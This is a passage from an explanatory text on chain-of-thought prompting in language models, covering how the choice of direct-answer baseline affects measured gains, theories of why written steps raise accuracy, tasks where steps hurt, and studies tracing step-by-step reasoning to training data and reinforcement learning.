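Suppose a model scores *C* when asked for steps and *F* when forced to answer directly. When only requested to answer directly, it writes steps anyway on a share *w* of the questions. If those steps are as good as the ones it writes on request, and its short answers are as good as forced ones, its requested accuracy *R* is a mixture of the two:

$$R \approx wC + (1-w)F$$

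Subtracting this from *C* gives the gain that a researcher would measure against requested answers:

$$C - R \approx (1-w)(C-F)$$

If the model never writes steps without being asked, the measured gain is the full difference, *C* − *F*. If it writes them half the time, the measured gain is half as large. If it always writes them, the measured gain is zero, however much the steps help. A medical trial would have the same problem if many patients in the control group took the drug.

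Ariel and colleagues used the share of long answers as an estimate of *w*. The table applies the formula to some of the larger models they tested. Its last two columns compare the predicted gain with the gain they measured.

| Model and test | Forced | Requested | With steps | *w* | Predicted gain | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, GSM8K | 34.5% | 56.4% | 95.1% | 41% | 35.5 | 38.8 |
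| Llama 3.1 70B, MATH-500 | 26.0% | 28.0% | 68.9% | 8% | 39.5 | 40.9 |
| Mistral Large 3, GSM8K | 56.2% | 56.5% | 96.8% | 0% | 40.5 | 40.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, MATH-500 | 56.6% | 71.6% | 97.0% | 39% | 24.8 | 25.5 |

Writing out steps raised Llama 3.1 70B's score on GSM8K by about 61 points compared with forcing it to answer directly, but by only 39 compared with asking it to. The gap between these two gains was much smaller on MATH-500, where the model seldom gave long answers.

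The most striking case was Qwen4-Max, a commercial model from Alibaba, which Ariel and colleagues ran with its reasoning mode off. It was the most accurate of the 36 models they tested on both mathematics sets. On 398 problems from MATH-500, it gave long answers 79% of the time when asked for only the answer. Writing out steps raised its accuracy by 2.7 points over requested answers and by 16.0 points over forced ones. The formula predicts a gain of 3.4 points over requested answers (0.21 × 16.0), so unrequested steps account for nearly all of the difference between the two gains. The 2.7-point gain alone could easily be taken to mean that the model barely benefited from written steps.

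Another experiment gives more direct evidence that the steps were responsible. Ariel and colleagues reworded only the sentence of the prompt that asked for the final answer. Some wordings led a model to give long answers more often than others did. In all 28 cases where the share of long answers varied by at least 20 points (13 models on GSM8K and 15 on MATH-500), requested accuracy rose with that share. Forced accuracy hardly changed.

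The formula is still an approximation. On MATH-500, answers were right 38.0% of the time when the prompt asked for a long answer and 46.9% when it asked for steps on the same questions, perhaps because some of the long answers contained no reasoning. The correction also failed on HotpotQA, a test of questions about Wikipedia passages, where many answers are long names and steps hardly helped.

Forcing a direct answer by starting the model's reply can also change what it answers. Qwen3.5 122B almost never gave long answers on GSM8K, but it scored 51.2% when forced to answer directly and 40.2% when asked to. For this model, the gain from written reasoning was therefore larger when measured against requested answers. Ariel and colleagues conclude that neither kind of direct answer isolates the effect of written reasoning.

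The gains reported in 2022 are probably less affected, because Kojima and colleagues' direct answers left no room for steps and Wei and colleagues' answer-only examples would have discouraged them. Ariel and colleagues found that five answer-only examples cut the share of long answers on GSM8K from 43.7% to 4.0%, as the imitation account would predict. The examples also lowered average accuracy by 5.7 points, because they stopped models from writing steps that helped. Compared with forced answers, which already had no steps, the same kind of examples raised accuracy by 2.9 points.

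### Whether asking for steps still helps

In 2025, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues published *The decreasing value of chain of thought in prompting*. As Ariel and colleagues summarise it, asking for steps still helped non-reasoning models, especially older or smaller ones that didn't write steps unprompted, but helped reasoning models only negligibly. The report used two direct conditions, one that asked for only the answer and one that gave the question with no instruction about how to reply.

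Most current models write steps for a maths problem without being asked. In Ariel and colleagues' panel, *w* was 1.00 on GSM8K under a prompt that didn't mention working, so the formula predicts no gain from asking for steps, even for a model that would lose 60 points without them. A reasoning model writes a trace before its reply whether or not the prompt asks for steps, so the comparison measures the effect of adding a second set of steps.

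The finding therefore suggests that users can often leave out "Let's think step by step" because the model will write steps anyway. It is much weaker evidence about how much the steps help.

The choice of baseline can also affect which models seem to benefit. For about one pair of models in five, switching the baseline from requested answers to forced ones reversed which model gained more. On MATH-500, gains against forced answers rose by about 1.07 points for each additional point of a model's baseline accuracy, while gains against requested answers barely rose (0.03 points). A study that used requested answers could therefore miss most of the advantage that stronger models get from steps.

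It is unclear how much of Meincke and colleagues' results this explains, because Ariel and colleagues did not rerun that study with forced answers. Steps also help little on some kinds of questions, whichever baseline is used. The pattern is less consistent for model size than for accuracy. When Ariel and colleagues compared models of different sizes from the same series on MATH-500, larger models gained more from steps in seven of eight series against requested answers, but in only four of eight against forced answers.

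The latest flagship models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer accept requests with reasoning switched off. To get a direct answer from one of them, a researcher has to ask for one, which may not work, or write the start of the model's reply where the developer allows that.

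## Why writing the steps raises accuracy, and on which tasks

Llama 3.1 70B solved far more GSM8K problems when it wrote out steps than when software forced it to answer directly. The model's weights and the information given about each problem were the same both times, so the gain must come from writing out the steps.

Researchers have proposed three explanations for why writing the steps raises accuracy. The first is that each token the model writes allows more computation, because the network runs through its layers again. The second is that a model may handle each small part of a problem well but the whole problem badly. The third is that writers in the training text often connect A with B and B with C but seldom A with C, so writing B down helps the model get from A to C. All three could be true, but they predict gains on different tasks.

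### More computation

GPT-3, PaLM and Llama are all transformers, networks with a fixed number of layers. Each layer calculates a new list of numbers for every token, using the previous layer's lists for that token and the tokens before it. A layer can do many calculations in parallel, but a calculation that needs another's result has to wait for a later layer. The number of layers therefore limits how many calculations can build on one another in one run. Writing a token gets around this limit because the token goes back in at the bottom layer, where the next run can build on it.

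Suppose five cups stand in a row and someone reads out a long list of instructions for rearranging them. A person would keep track by writing down the new order after each instruction. A model that does the same makes one easy update at a time, while a model that answers directly has to combine all the instructions within its layers.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that how much the steps add depends on how many there are. The table gives the paper's results for an input of *n* tokens. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and a size that grows no faster than some power of the input length. Most complexity theorists believe the cup problem lies outside TC⁰.

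| Steps written | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | At most slightly more, with no concrete problem known to benefit |
| Proportional to *n* | Anything a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do in one pass over the input, such as tracking the cups |
| Up to a fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

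Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* why a few steps add so little. For an input of *n* = 1,000 tokens, log₂ *n* steps is about 10, and ten tokens that are each 0 or 1 can form only 1,024 traces. A circuit could try all of them in parallel and keep the consistent one without more layers.

Their main result is that a transformer writing *T* steps can carry out any circuit with *T* logic gates. In the proof, the model writes the output of one gate per token. For example, suppose a circuit takes the inputs 0 and 1, flips the first, and then checks whether the result and the second input are both 1. The model writes 1 for the flip, looks back at that 1 and the second input, and writes 1 again. Each token needs only the same few layers, however deep the circuit is, because the model just looks up two earlier values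 and combines them.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, proved similar results for two school mathematics tasks: evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving sets of linear equations. A network with a fixed number of layers would have to grow faster than any power of the problem's length to answer directly. If it writes out the steps, five layers and a fixed width are enough for expressions of any length. Each step does one operation and copies out the rest of the expression, much as a pupil would. The proof uses remainders after division by a prime so that every number fits in a single token.

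Feng and colleagues also trained small transformers on a million examples of each task. Three-layer models that wrote out the steps were almost perfect, even on equations with five unknowns, where a correct trace takes about 500 tokens. Models with up to five layers that answered directly mostly stayed below 60% accuracy.

This comparison has the same problem as the one on GSM8K, where Cobbe and colleagues' answer-only model had never seen steps in training. Li and colleagues therefore added a third group of models, which they trained to predict every partial result, such as the order of the cups after each instruction, but which could not write the results down and read them back. These models got the same information from training as the ones that wrote steps. They did better than models trained only on answers, but on tasks like the cup problem they still did much worse than models that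 wrote steps, especially when they had few layers. For those tasks, most of the benefit came from writing the steps rather than from learning from them.

### What the theorems leave open

These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training a model to predict web text will find them. The impossibility results also apply only once a problem is too long for the model's number of layers, and they don't establish how long that is for a given model.

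A two-digit multiplication such as 27 × 14 is a short calculation, and multiplication is in TC⁰ however many digits the numbers have, so these theorems can't explain why GPT-3 did so badly at it. GPT-3 must have failed to learn a method that its layers could have carried out.

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit that applies to any transformer, however it was trained. If software replaces the trace with text that doesn't depend on it, the model can't score higher on a task than the best circuit with a fixed number of layers, a score the paper calls the task's ceiling. For a version of the cup problem with 60 possible answers, the ceiling on long inputs is chance, or 1 in 60. Small transformers that wrote traces solved it for lists of 8 to 128 instructions, but fell to chance when the researchers erased the traces. Models that answered directly solved only short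 lists, though those with more layers could handle longer ones.

The same researchers erased the traces of open-weight reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Accuracy on MATH-500 and AIME, a harder school competition, fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. It isn't clear how much of the loss comes from the limit on layers, because the ceiling for these tests is unknown and reasoning models have had a lot of training in answering after a trace but little in answering without one.

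### Dots in place of steps

A row of dots before the answer did not raise LaMDA's accuracy, and Li and colleagues say their theory explains why. A dot carries no result forward for the model's next run to use.

But dots can still help, because the network can do a different calculation at each one, in its internal numbers, and combine the results when it answers. This lets it do more calculations in parallel, but not a longer series in which each depends on the last. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) tested this with a puzzle suited to parallel work. The model sees a list of codes and has to say whether any three of them sum to zero, adding each digit position separately and keeping only the last digit of each total. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three work, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both equal 10, which ends in 0.

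A transformer with four layers and 34 million parameters was trained on lists of three-digit codes. On lists of twelve codes, it got 66% right when it answered immediately, which is close to guessing, and 100% right when it answered after a row of dots. On lists of six, it didn't need the dots.

Training on dots alone did not teach the models this skill. The researchers had to mix in written traces that listed the sum of every pair of codes, which the network could calculate at the same time. When they used traces in which later steps depended on earlier ones, eight of nine models did not learn to do anything useful with the dots. Most human solutions also have steps that depend on earlier ones, so a model that learned from them probably wouldn't pick up the skill.

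This fits what Pfau and colleagues report about Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, which did no better with filler text than without it. It also suggests that LaMDA's failure had as much to do with its training as with the limits in Li and colleagues' theory. Newer models may differ. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) cites a post in which the researcher Ryan Greenblatt reports that recent models can do better at mathematics without written steps when given filler tokens or repeats of the problem.

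### Smaller steps

*NN Inner Monologue* offers an explanation based on how errors multiply, which does not depend on a limit on layers. In its simple model, a five-step solution is right 59% of the time if each step is 90% reliable (0.9⁵), and 95% of the time if each step is 99% reliable (0.99⁵). Gwern suggests that writing out the steps produces this kind of improvement because it replaces one hard prediction with several easier ones. He guesses that a model answering directly might have to be more than ten times as large to gain as much.

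This account explains the 27 × 14 example better than the theorems do. Sums like 270 + 108 are easier to learn than two-digit products, so a model can reliably get each step right and still be bad at giving the product without writing the steps.

Multiplying 90% by itself five times assumes that errors are independent. The exact formula is

$$P(\text{all steps right}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(\text{step } i \text{ right} \mid \text{all earlier steps right})$$

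and it reduces to 0.9⁵ only if every step is equally hard and success so far makes success on the next step no more likely. Suppose instead that a model fully understands 90% of problems and misreads the rest, getting every step of those wrong. Each step is still right 90% of the time, but so is the whole solution. Real errors seem to be a mixture, since LaMDA's wrong solutions included both isolated slips and misunderstood problems.

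The formula also treats every slip as fatal. A model that checks its work can recover from some of them.

Splitting a problem into more steps makes each step easier but gives the model more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of error if it does everything in one step, and that this risk falls with the square of the number of steps. Suppose each step also carries a fixed 1% risk of an error such as miscopying a number.

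| Number of steps | Each step right | Whole solution right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.0% | 59% |
| 2 | 89.0% | 79% |
| 5 | 97.4% | 88% |
| 10 | 98.6% | 87% |
| 20 | 98.9% | 80% |

The figures are invented, but studies consistently find that accuracy first rises with the length of the reasoning and then declines, according to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026). *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes work by Wu and colleagues, who explain this pattern by errors that build up from step to step. They also found that the best length is shorter for more capable models, which makes sense if those models can safely take bigger steps.

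The same arithmetic can explain why writing steps lowered the accuracy of the smallest models in 2022. A model that gets each step right 40% of the time solves a four-step problem 2.6% of the time, which may be worse than guessing the answer from the question's surface features.

### Facts that never appear together

Suppose some botany papers report that 90% of plants with a certain gene have thick leaves. Other papers report that 80% of thick-leaved plants survive a drought, compared with 10% of thin-leaved ones. No paper mentions both the gene and droughts. Call the gene A, thick leaves B and survival C. If the gene affects survival only through the leaves, a plant with the gene survives with probability

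$$P(C \mid A) = \sum_{B} P(C \mid B)\,P(B \mid A) = 0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.73$$

A model trained on these papers has never seen text that connects A with C. If it answers directly, it will tend to give the survival rate for plants in general, which is about 28% if a quarter of all plants have thick leaves. If it first writes down whether the plant has thick leaves, it can use what it learned from both sets of papers. Each trace then gives an estimate of either 80% or 10%, and only the average over many traces comes to 73%. This is one reason sampling several traces can help.

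The idea comes from *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023), which gives the example of a question about the climate of France's capital. Wikipedia's country pages name the capital and its city pages describe the climate, so it helps a model to write "Paris" first.

Writing the steps provably helps in a simple case, a chain of variables in which each depends only on the one before. The training text contains only neighbouring pairs, and training also pulls the model slightly towards treating all values as equally likely. For two variables that never appear together, nothing counteracts that pull, so the direct estimate is an even guess. Working through the variables in between gives an estimate that lies between an even guess and the truth. If the truth is 73% and the estimate moves 80% of the way there from 50%, the error shrinks from 23 points to under 5.

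They generated ten artificial worlds, each with 100 yes-or-no variables that influenced one another. They trained a small transformer from scratch on a million short descriptions of each world. Each description covered only a few variables that were close together in the network of influences. They then asked about pairs of strongly related variables that had never appeared in the same description.

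The models were much more accurate when they wrote down values for other variables before answering. They did about as well choosing these variables themselves as when the researchers picked the ideal ones. Writing down irrelevant variables didn't help, even though it gave the network just as many extra runs, so the gain can't have come from the extra computation alone.

Two control conditions tested whether the local descriptions explained the benefit of writing steps. When descriptions covered nearly all the variables at once, writing steps made almost no difference. When descriptions grouped largely unrelated variables, the models never learned reliable links to chain together. For pairs of variables that appeared together in the local descriptions, direct answers were nearly perfect.

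Local text also made learning faster. A model that trained on local descriptions and wrote steps gave accurate estimates after about 120 million tokens. A model trained on everything at once, including the pairs in question, needed more than three times as much training to match that accuracy when answering directly.

This complicates the imitation account a little, because the training text contained no worked solutions. The models chained together plain descriptions and still answered more accurately. However, every description named a target variable first and gave its value last, so the models had learned to write other facts before the target's value. They picked up the habit of writing steps from the format of the text, as the imitation account would predict, but the steps helped because of how the text divided up the facts.

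The experiment is very different from ordinary language. The researchers note that it applies more to prompts like "Let's think step by step" than to prompts with worked examples. They also note that their proof doesn't explain why real transformers fall back on general frequencies instead of guessing evenly.

Xinyi Wang, Amayuelas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Reasoning Ability of Language Models*, also treat reasoning as a way of linking facts from different texts. They trained small transformers on random walks through a database of facts. A walk might say that one country neighbours a second and that the second lies in a certain region. They then asked for facts missing from the database, such as the region of the first country. They compared the model's answers with a score that adds up the evidence from every type of path:

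$$S(e_2 \mid e_1, r) = \sum_{h} w_r(h)\,P(e_2 \mid e_1, h)$$

Here *h* is a type of path, such as "neighbour of, then located in". *P* is the chance that a random walk of that type leads from *e*₁ to *e*₂, and *w* is how strongly that type of path supports the relation *r*. The model's probabilities were closer to this weighted sum than to one that counted all types of path equally, and its answers were at least as accurate as those from the weighted sum. So it had learned that some types of path are better evidence than others.

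These models could answer without writing out the path, whereas Prystawski and colleagues' models failed when they skipped it. The training text probably explains the difference. A random walk often puts both ends of a path in the same paragraph, while Prystawski and colleagues made sure that the two variables never appeared together.

Xinyi Wang and colleagues also applied the idea to mathematics. They cut existing solutions into steps, joined steps from different solutions that had reached a similar point, and trained models on the recombined solutions. These models scored higher on GSM8K, AQuA and a third set of word problems than models given ordinary training on solutions. Wang and colleagues call their account one of many valid explanations of how models come to reason.

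### Where the gains are

The three explanations lead to different expectations about which tasks should benefit.

| Explanation | Steps should help most when | Steps should add little when |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | Each part depends on the result of the part before, for many rounds | The work is short, or the network can do it side by side |
| Smaller steps | The model is much better at the parts than at the whole | The whole is already easy, or the parts are no easier |
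| Text statistics | The question links facts that rarely appear together | The training text already connects the question with its answer |

*To CoT or not to CoT?*, by Sprague and colleagues, has the broadest evidence. They searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 1,218 comparisons of answers with and without steps, spread across 110 papers. Steps raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, average accuracy was 56.8% with steps and 56.1% without.

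Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets found the same pattern. Writing the steps raised accuracy by up to 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, but barely changed scores on commonsense, language understanding and reading comprehension. They checked that models asked for a direct answer gave it early in the reply, which makes it less likely that unrequested steps raised the direct-answer scores and hid a gain.

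On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of subjects, up to 95% of the total gain from writing the steps came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's reply. One exception in the survey was a set of MMLU questions about moral scenarios. These involve no mathematics, but each asks for two separate judgments in a single answer, so the model can make each judgment in turn.

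Sprague and colleagues separated planning (turning a problem into equations or logical statements) from execution (working them out), and found that most of the gain from writing steps came in execution. Models did even better when they wrote the plan and a program solved it exactly. This fits both the computational account and the account based on smaller steps, because during execution later results depend on earlier ones and small errors add up.

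The evidence less clearly supports the account based on the statistics of text, which predicts that writing steps will improve accuracy on factual questions that require joining facts from separate places. Sprague and colleagues tested such questions with the MuSiQue dataset and found no overall improvement. But MuSiQue normally supplies the passages that contain the facts, so they already appear together in the prompt, which removes the difficulty that steps are supposed to solve. A fairer test would ask models to join facts from memory. For now, the best evidence for this account comes from experiments in artificial worlds.

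On many commonsense questions, none of the three mechanisms can help much. One such question is where on a river you can hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day. The answer is a waterfall, and a model either makes that association or doesn't, with no partial result to carry forward.

### Where steps hurt

Writing out steps makes models less accurate on some tasks. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) looked for such tasks in psychology research, among those that people do worse when they put their thinking into words. In one task, the model saw 15 strings of letters that followed a hidden set of rules and had to decide whether a new string followed them too. Half of the new strings did, so guessing would score 50%.

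| Model | Direct answer | With steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9% | 57.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% | 67.7% |

OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 57.7% on a sample of these problems, while GPT-4o scored 94.0% on the same sample when it answered directly. GPT-4o's own 23-point drop is better evidence that the steps lowered accuracy, because the 36-point gap is between two different models.

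A network can compare a new string with 15 others in one run by picking up on which letters tend to follow which. When it writes steps, it has to put the pattern into words, and it may then rely on a rule that is wrong or too simple. The steps mostly add ways to fail, because they don't split the task into easier parts.

Writing out steps also hurt performance on two other tasks. In one, models had to pick out a face they had just seen from a set of five. All five fit the same description, down to hair type and eye colour, so they couldn't be told apart in words. All six models that could read images did worse with steps. In the other task, models had to learn to sort items into groups, where most items followed a simple rule but some were exceptions. With steps, they needed up to 331% more rounds of practice, perhaps because they kept returning to the simple rule.

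However, the tasks on which deliberation hurts people only roughly predict where writing steps will hurt a model. Liu and colleagues tested models on six tasks on which deliberation makes people perform worse, and the final version of their paper, from 2025, reports clear losses on only three. On the others, steps sometimes helped, sometimes hurt and sometimes made no difference. One of these required weighing a long list of features, which strains a person's memory, whereas a model has the whole list in its input.

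Recent tests have compared newer models with their reasoning mode on and off. *BrainBench* (2026) found that extended reasoning helped with questions about what a speaker really meant. It hurt on some trick questions and some questions about everyday physics, where the model sometimes started with the right answer and then changed it to a wrong one. On tasks about the letters in a string, such as spotting palindromes, *SyntaxBench* (2026) found that Qwen3.6-27B scored lower with its reasoning mode on, while Gemma 4 31B scored almost the same either way. Both models were already close to perfect on several of these tasks, so writing out steps could barely raise their scores but had many chances to introduce a mistake.

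## Tracing step-by-step reasoning to the training data

If GPT-3 learned to write steps from people's solutions, a copy trained without those solutions should not write steps. Testing this would require training a second GPT-3, and only OpenAI has the data. Researchers first compared existing models whose training data differed, which gave weaker evidence. Later they estimated how much individual documents affected a model's answers, and in 2026 they edited an open model's training data and retrained the model.

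### The code hypothesis

One early theory was that models learned to reason in steps from computer programs. Fu, Peng and Khot (2022) proposed it in a blog post about where OpenAI's models got their abilities. A program sets out a procedure line by line, so a model that has learned to predict programs might also be better at breaking a word problem into steps.

The evidence came from comparing models. The original GPT-3, which OpenAI had not trained specifically on code, was poor at chains of thought. Text-davinci-001 was also poor at them despite its instruction tuning, which suggested that instruction tuning wasn't the cause. Code-davinci-002, which OpenAI had very likely trained on both text and code, was good at them, and so were the models OpenAI built on it. PaLM, whose training data was 5% code, was good at them too. Fu and colleagues called code the "number one suspect" but acknowledged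 that the evidence was all correlational.

The pattern has other possible explanations. Code-davinci-002 was a newer model, and OpenAI published little about what else it had changed. Both older models had also gained a great deal from writing steps in Kojima and colleagues' tests, so they were better at chains of thought than the argument implies. GPT-3's training text must also have included some code, because in 2020 the model recommended a function called recursive_sum() to one of Robertson's readers.

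Ma, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?*, tested the idea by comparing two models of the same size. One was PanGu, an existing model trained on 100 gigabytes of text. They trained the other from scratch on a similar 100 gigabytes of text plus 50 gigabytes of Python code. The table also includes a larger PanGu trained on text.

| Test | Text only, 2.6 billion parameters | Text and code, 2.6 billion | Text only, 13 billion |
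|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 36.4% | 40.9% | 45.5% |
| Chinese law exam | 27.0% | 28.7% | 27.0% |
| Science questions | 45.9% | 46.1% | 45.2% |
| Analogies | 32.2% | 36.1% | 35.5% |
| Questions about code | 47.0% | 50.5% | 46.9% |

The model trained with code did better than the text model of the same size on every test, but usually only slightly. The logic scores are all multiples of 1/22, which suggests that the test had 22 questions and that the model with code got one more right. That model was also trained on 50% more data, and its vocabulary was three times as large. These scores don't measure chain-of-thought reasoning, because the models wrote no steps. Software compared the probabilities each model assigned to the possible answers. When Ma and colleagues added code during instruction tuning instead, general reasoning improved on some tests and got worse on others.

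Researchers can separate the effect of code from the effect of more data by keeping the total amount of data fixed, so that code replaces some of the text. According to the 2024 version of *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, by Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen, Aryabumi and colleagues did this throughout their 2024 study of code in pretraining. The 2025 version of Petty and colleagues' paper reports experiments of this kind and others that added code to a fixed amount of text. Code made performance more uneven, raising scores on the top quarter of tasks, but more of it could lower scores on purely linguistic tasks and on tasks that needed factual knowledge.

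The controlled comparisons indicate that code helps with some tasks, but they don't show that models need it to write out steps. The survey *Code to Think, Think to Code* (2025) nonetheless states as a general fact that code strengthens reasoning by giving models structured patterns to follow.

### Which documents affect an answer

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues looked at individual training documents. Suppose a model works out (7 − 4) × 7 by writing that 7 − 4 = 3 and 3 × 7 = 21. It might have memorized both results and put them together, or it might have learned a procedure from texts that do similar sums with other numbers. Ruis, who led the study, expected to find memorized results.

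The researchers used influence functions, a technique from statistics that estimates how a model would change if one document counted for slightly more in training. The formula is

$$\mathcal{I}_f(x) = -\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(x, \theta)$$

Here *x* is a document, θ is the model's weights, and *f* is the log-probability of the reply under study. Reading from the right, ∇*L*(*x*, θ) is how the loss on the document changes with each weight, which determines how training on the document moves the weights. *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the movement in directions where changing the weights would sharply raise that loss. ∇*f* converts the change in the weights into a change in the log-probability of the reply.

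For a model with one parameter, if the document's loss has a gradient of −2, the total loss has a second derivative of 4, and *f* has a gradient of 3, the influence is −3 × ¼ × (−2) = 1.5. The influence is positive, so giving the document more weight in training would make the reply more probable.

For a model with 7 billion weights, *H* would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so the researchers had to approximate it. They treated the layers as independent and left out the attention parts, through which a token draws on earlier ones. To check the method, they removed the most influential documents from a smaller fine-tuning set and retrained the model. Accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

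The researchers studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and a sample of 5 million documents from their pretraining data, or about 2.5 billion tokens. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones. The mathematical questions involved two-step arithmetic, finding the slope of a line between two points, or solving a linear equation. The researchers chose types of problem that the models got right at least 80% of the time when they wrote out the steps. They then measured each document's influence on the whole reply, including the steps.

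| What the researchers found | 7 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions whose answer was in the 500 most influential documents | 55% | 30% |
| Mathematical questions whose answer was there, whole or in steps | 7.4% | 0% |
| Slope questions with the method in the 100 most influential documents | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The first two rows count only questions the model answered correctly. The most influential document for the question about the world's tallest mountain contained the answer. Influential documents for the slope questions included a JavaScript function that calculates (*y*₂ − *y*₁)/(*x*₂ − *x*₁) and an exam question about the same formula.

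For 13 of the 20 two-step sums, the researchers found documents in the sample that contained the result of a step, but those documents were not among the 500 most influential.

Documents that made one slope solution more probable also tended to make other slope solutions more probable. In one typical pair of questions with the same steps but different numbers, the influence scores of all 5 million documents had a correlation of 0.89. The average correlation for pairs of factual questions was 0.06 in the smaller model and 0.03 in the larger one. Some of the effect came from formatting, since a pair with the same task but different formatting had a correlation of 0.55. For linear equations, which the larger model solved less reliably, the average correlation was 0.16.

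The study also gives the code hypothesis some support. Text from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, was ten times as common among the most influential documents for mathematical questions as in the sample, and other code was twice as common. But both were similarly common among the documents that made the replies less probable, so code evidently affects how these models do mathematics but does not always help.

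Ruis and colleagues could examine only a small part of the pretraining data, so the models may have relied on rare documents outside the sample that contained the answers. The researchers think this unlikely for such simple sums, and it wouldn't explain why the same documents mattered for many different questions. More puzzlingly, the two models' influence scores had almost no correlation (0.03 on average), even for identical slope questions, so a document's influence evidently depends heavily on the model that learns from it.

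The learning was also narrow. The researchers found no sign that documents about slopes helped models solve linear equations. This fits a fairly modest version of the imitation account, in which a model learns each method from texts that describe it or apply it to other numbers.

### Fixing the first two tokens

The influence scores indicate where a model learned a method, but not why it starts to write steps. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Sophie Wang, Dravid and colleagues, October 2026) examined how replies begin. The study mainly used Olmo-3-7B, a base model from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its models' training data and intermediate versions.

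Their prompt gave a problem from MATH-500 and ended with a reminder to put the answer on its own line after "Answer:". The reminder had no full stop, so the model often began its reply by adding one. It got the problem right 72% of the time when it then left a blank line, compared with 25% when it only started a new line. After a blank line, the next word was nearly always "Okay".

The researchers then used prefilling to begin every reply with a full stop and blank line (a single token), followed by "Okay". One problem was to find how many students a school has if 834 of them, or two-thirds, take music. The model gave the wrong answer, 1002, when its reply began with "Answer". When the reply began with "Okay", the model worked through the problem and correctly answered 1251.

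The best opening for Qwen3-14B, another base model, was "Alright" followed by a comma. The table compares the openings with reinforcement learning applied directly to the same base models.

| Model and test | No fixed opening | Fixed opening | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B, MATH-500 | 42.2% | 77.9% | 75.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B, GSM8K | 45.1% | 85.9% | 60.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B, AIME 2024 | 12.0% | 23.3% | 35.2% |
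| Qwen3-14B, MATH-500 | 72.2% | 86.6% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2024 | 10.1% | 30.0% | 26.6% |

Sophie Wang and colleagues found these openings without using the correct answers. They took 20 openings that the model was already likely to write, sampled 16 replies to each of 30 training problems, and picked the opening whose replies agreed most. This is much like taking a majority vote, except that the agreement chooses an opening instead of an answer. Without a fixed opening, Olmo needed a vote over nine replies to match the accuracy of one reply that began with "Okay".

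Given 16 attempts at each problem, Olmo solved 94.0% of MATH-500 problems at least once without the fixed opening and 95.4% with it. So the opening mostly increased how often Olmo solved problems it could already solve some of the time.

Replies that began with "Okay" were longer, averaging 6,700 tokens compared with 4,800, but length alone doesn't explain the gain, because some other openings produced replies about twice as long and still scored lower than no fixed opening. Replies with a random token after the blank line scored between 33% and 47%. Replies scored about 70% when "Okay" started the first or second paragraph, but 30% or less when it started a later one, compared with 38% for replies without it in the same test.

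### What reinforcement learning did to the opening

If *c* is the opening and *y* is the rest of the reply, the probability of the whole reply to a prompt *x* is

$$p(c, y \mid x) = p(c \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, c)$$

Reinforcement learning could raise accuracy by making good openings more likely (the first factor) or by improving what the model writes after them (the second). To find out which, Sophie Wang and colleagues trained both models for 300 steps on problems from MATH, rewarding correct answers. Olmo's probability of opening with "Okay" rose from 0.14 to 0.65, and Qwen's probability of opening with "Alright" rose from 0.04 to 0.58. Beyond the first two tokens, each model made similar predictions before and after training when given the same preceding text.

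In another test, one version of Olmo began the reply and the other finished it. The switch came two tokens after the first blank line.

| Version that began the reply | Version that finished it | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base model | 41.7% |
| Base model | After reinforcement learning | 43.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning | 75.1% |
| After reinforcement learning | Base model | 77.7% |

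Almost all of the gain came from the opening. The researchers also reached nearly the same accuracy without reinforcement learning, by changing one weight matrix in the last layer so that the model usually produced the opening by itself.

This is strong evidence about brief reinforcement learning on mathematics applied directly to a base model, but it may not hold for the longer, multi-stage training that companies use. Even here, Olmo scored 12 points higher on AIME 2024 after reinforcement learning than with the opening, so the opening didn't account for the whole gain. A fixed opening made almost no difference to Olmo-3-7B-Think, a version with full reasoning training, which scored 96.5% without it and 96.4% with it.

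### Replacing "okay" with "chicken"

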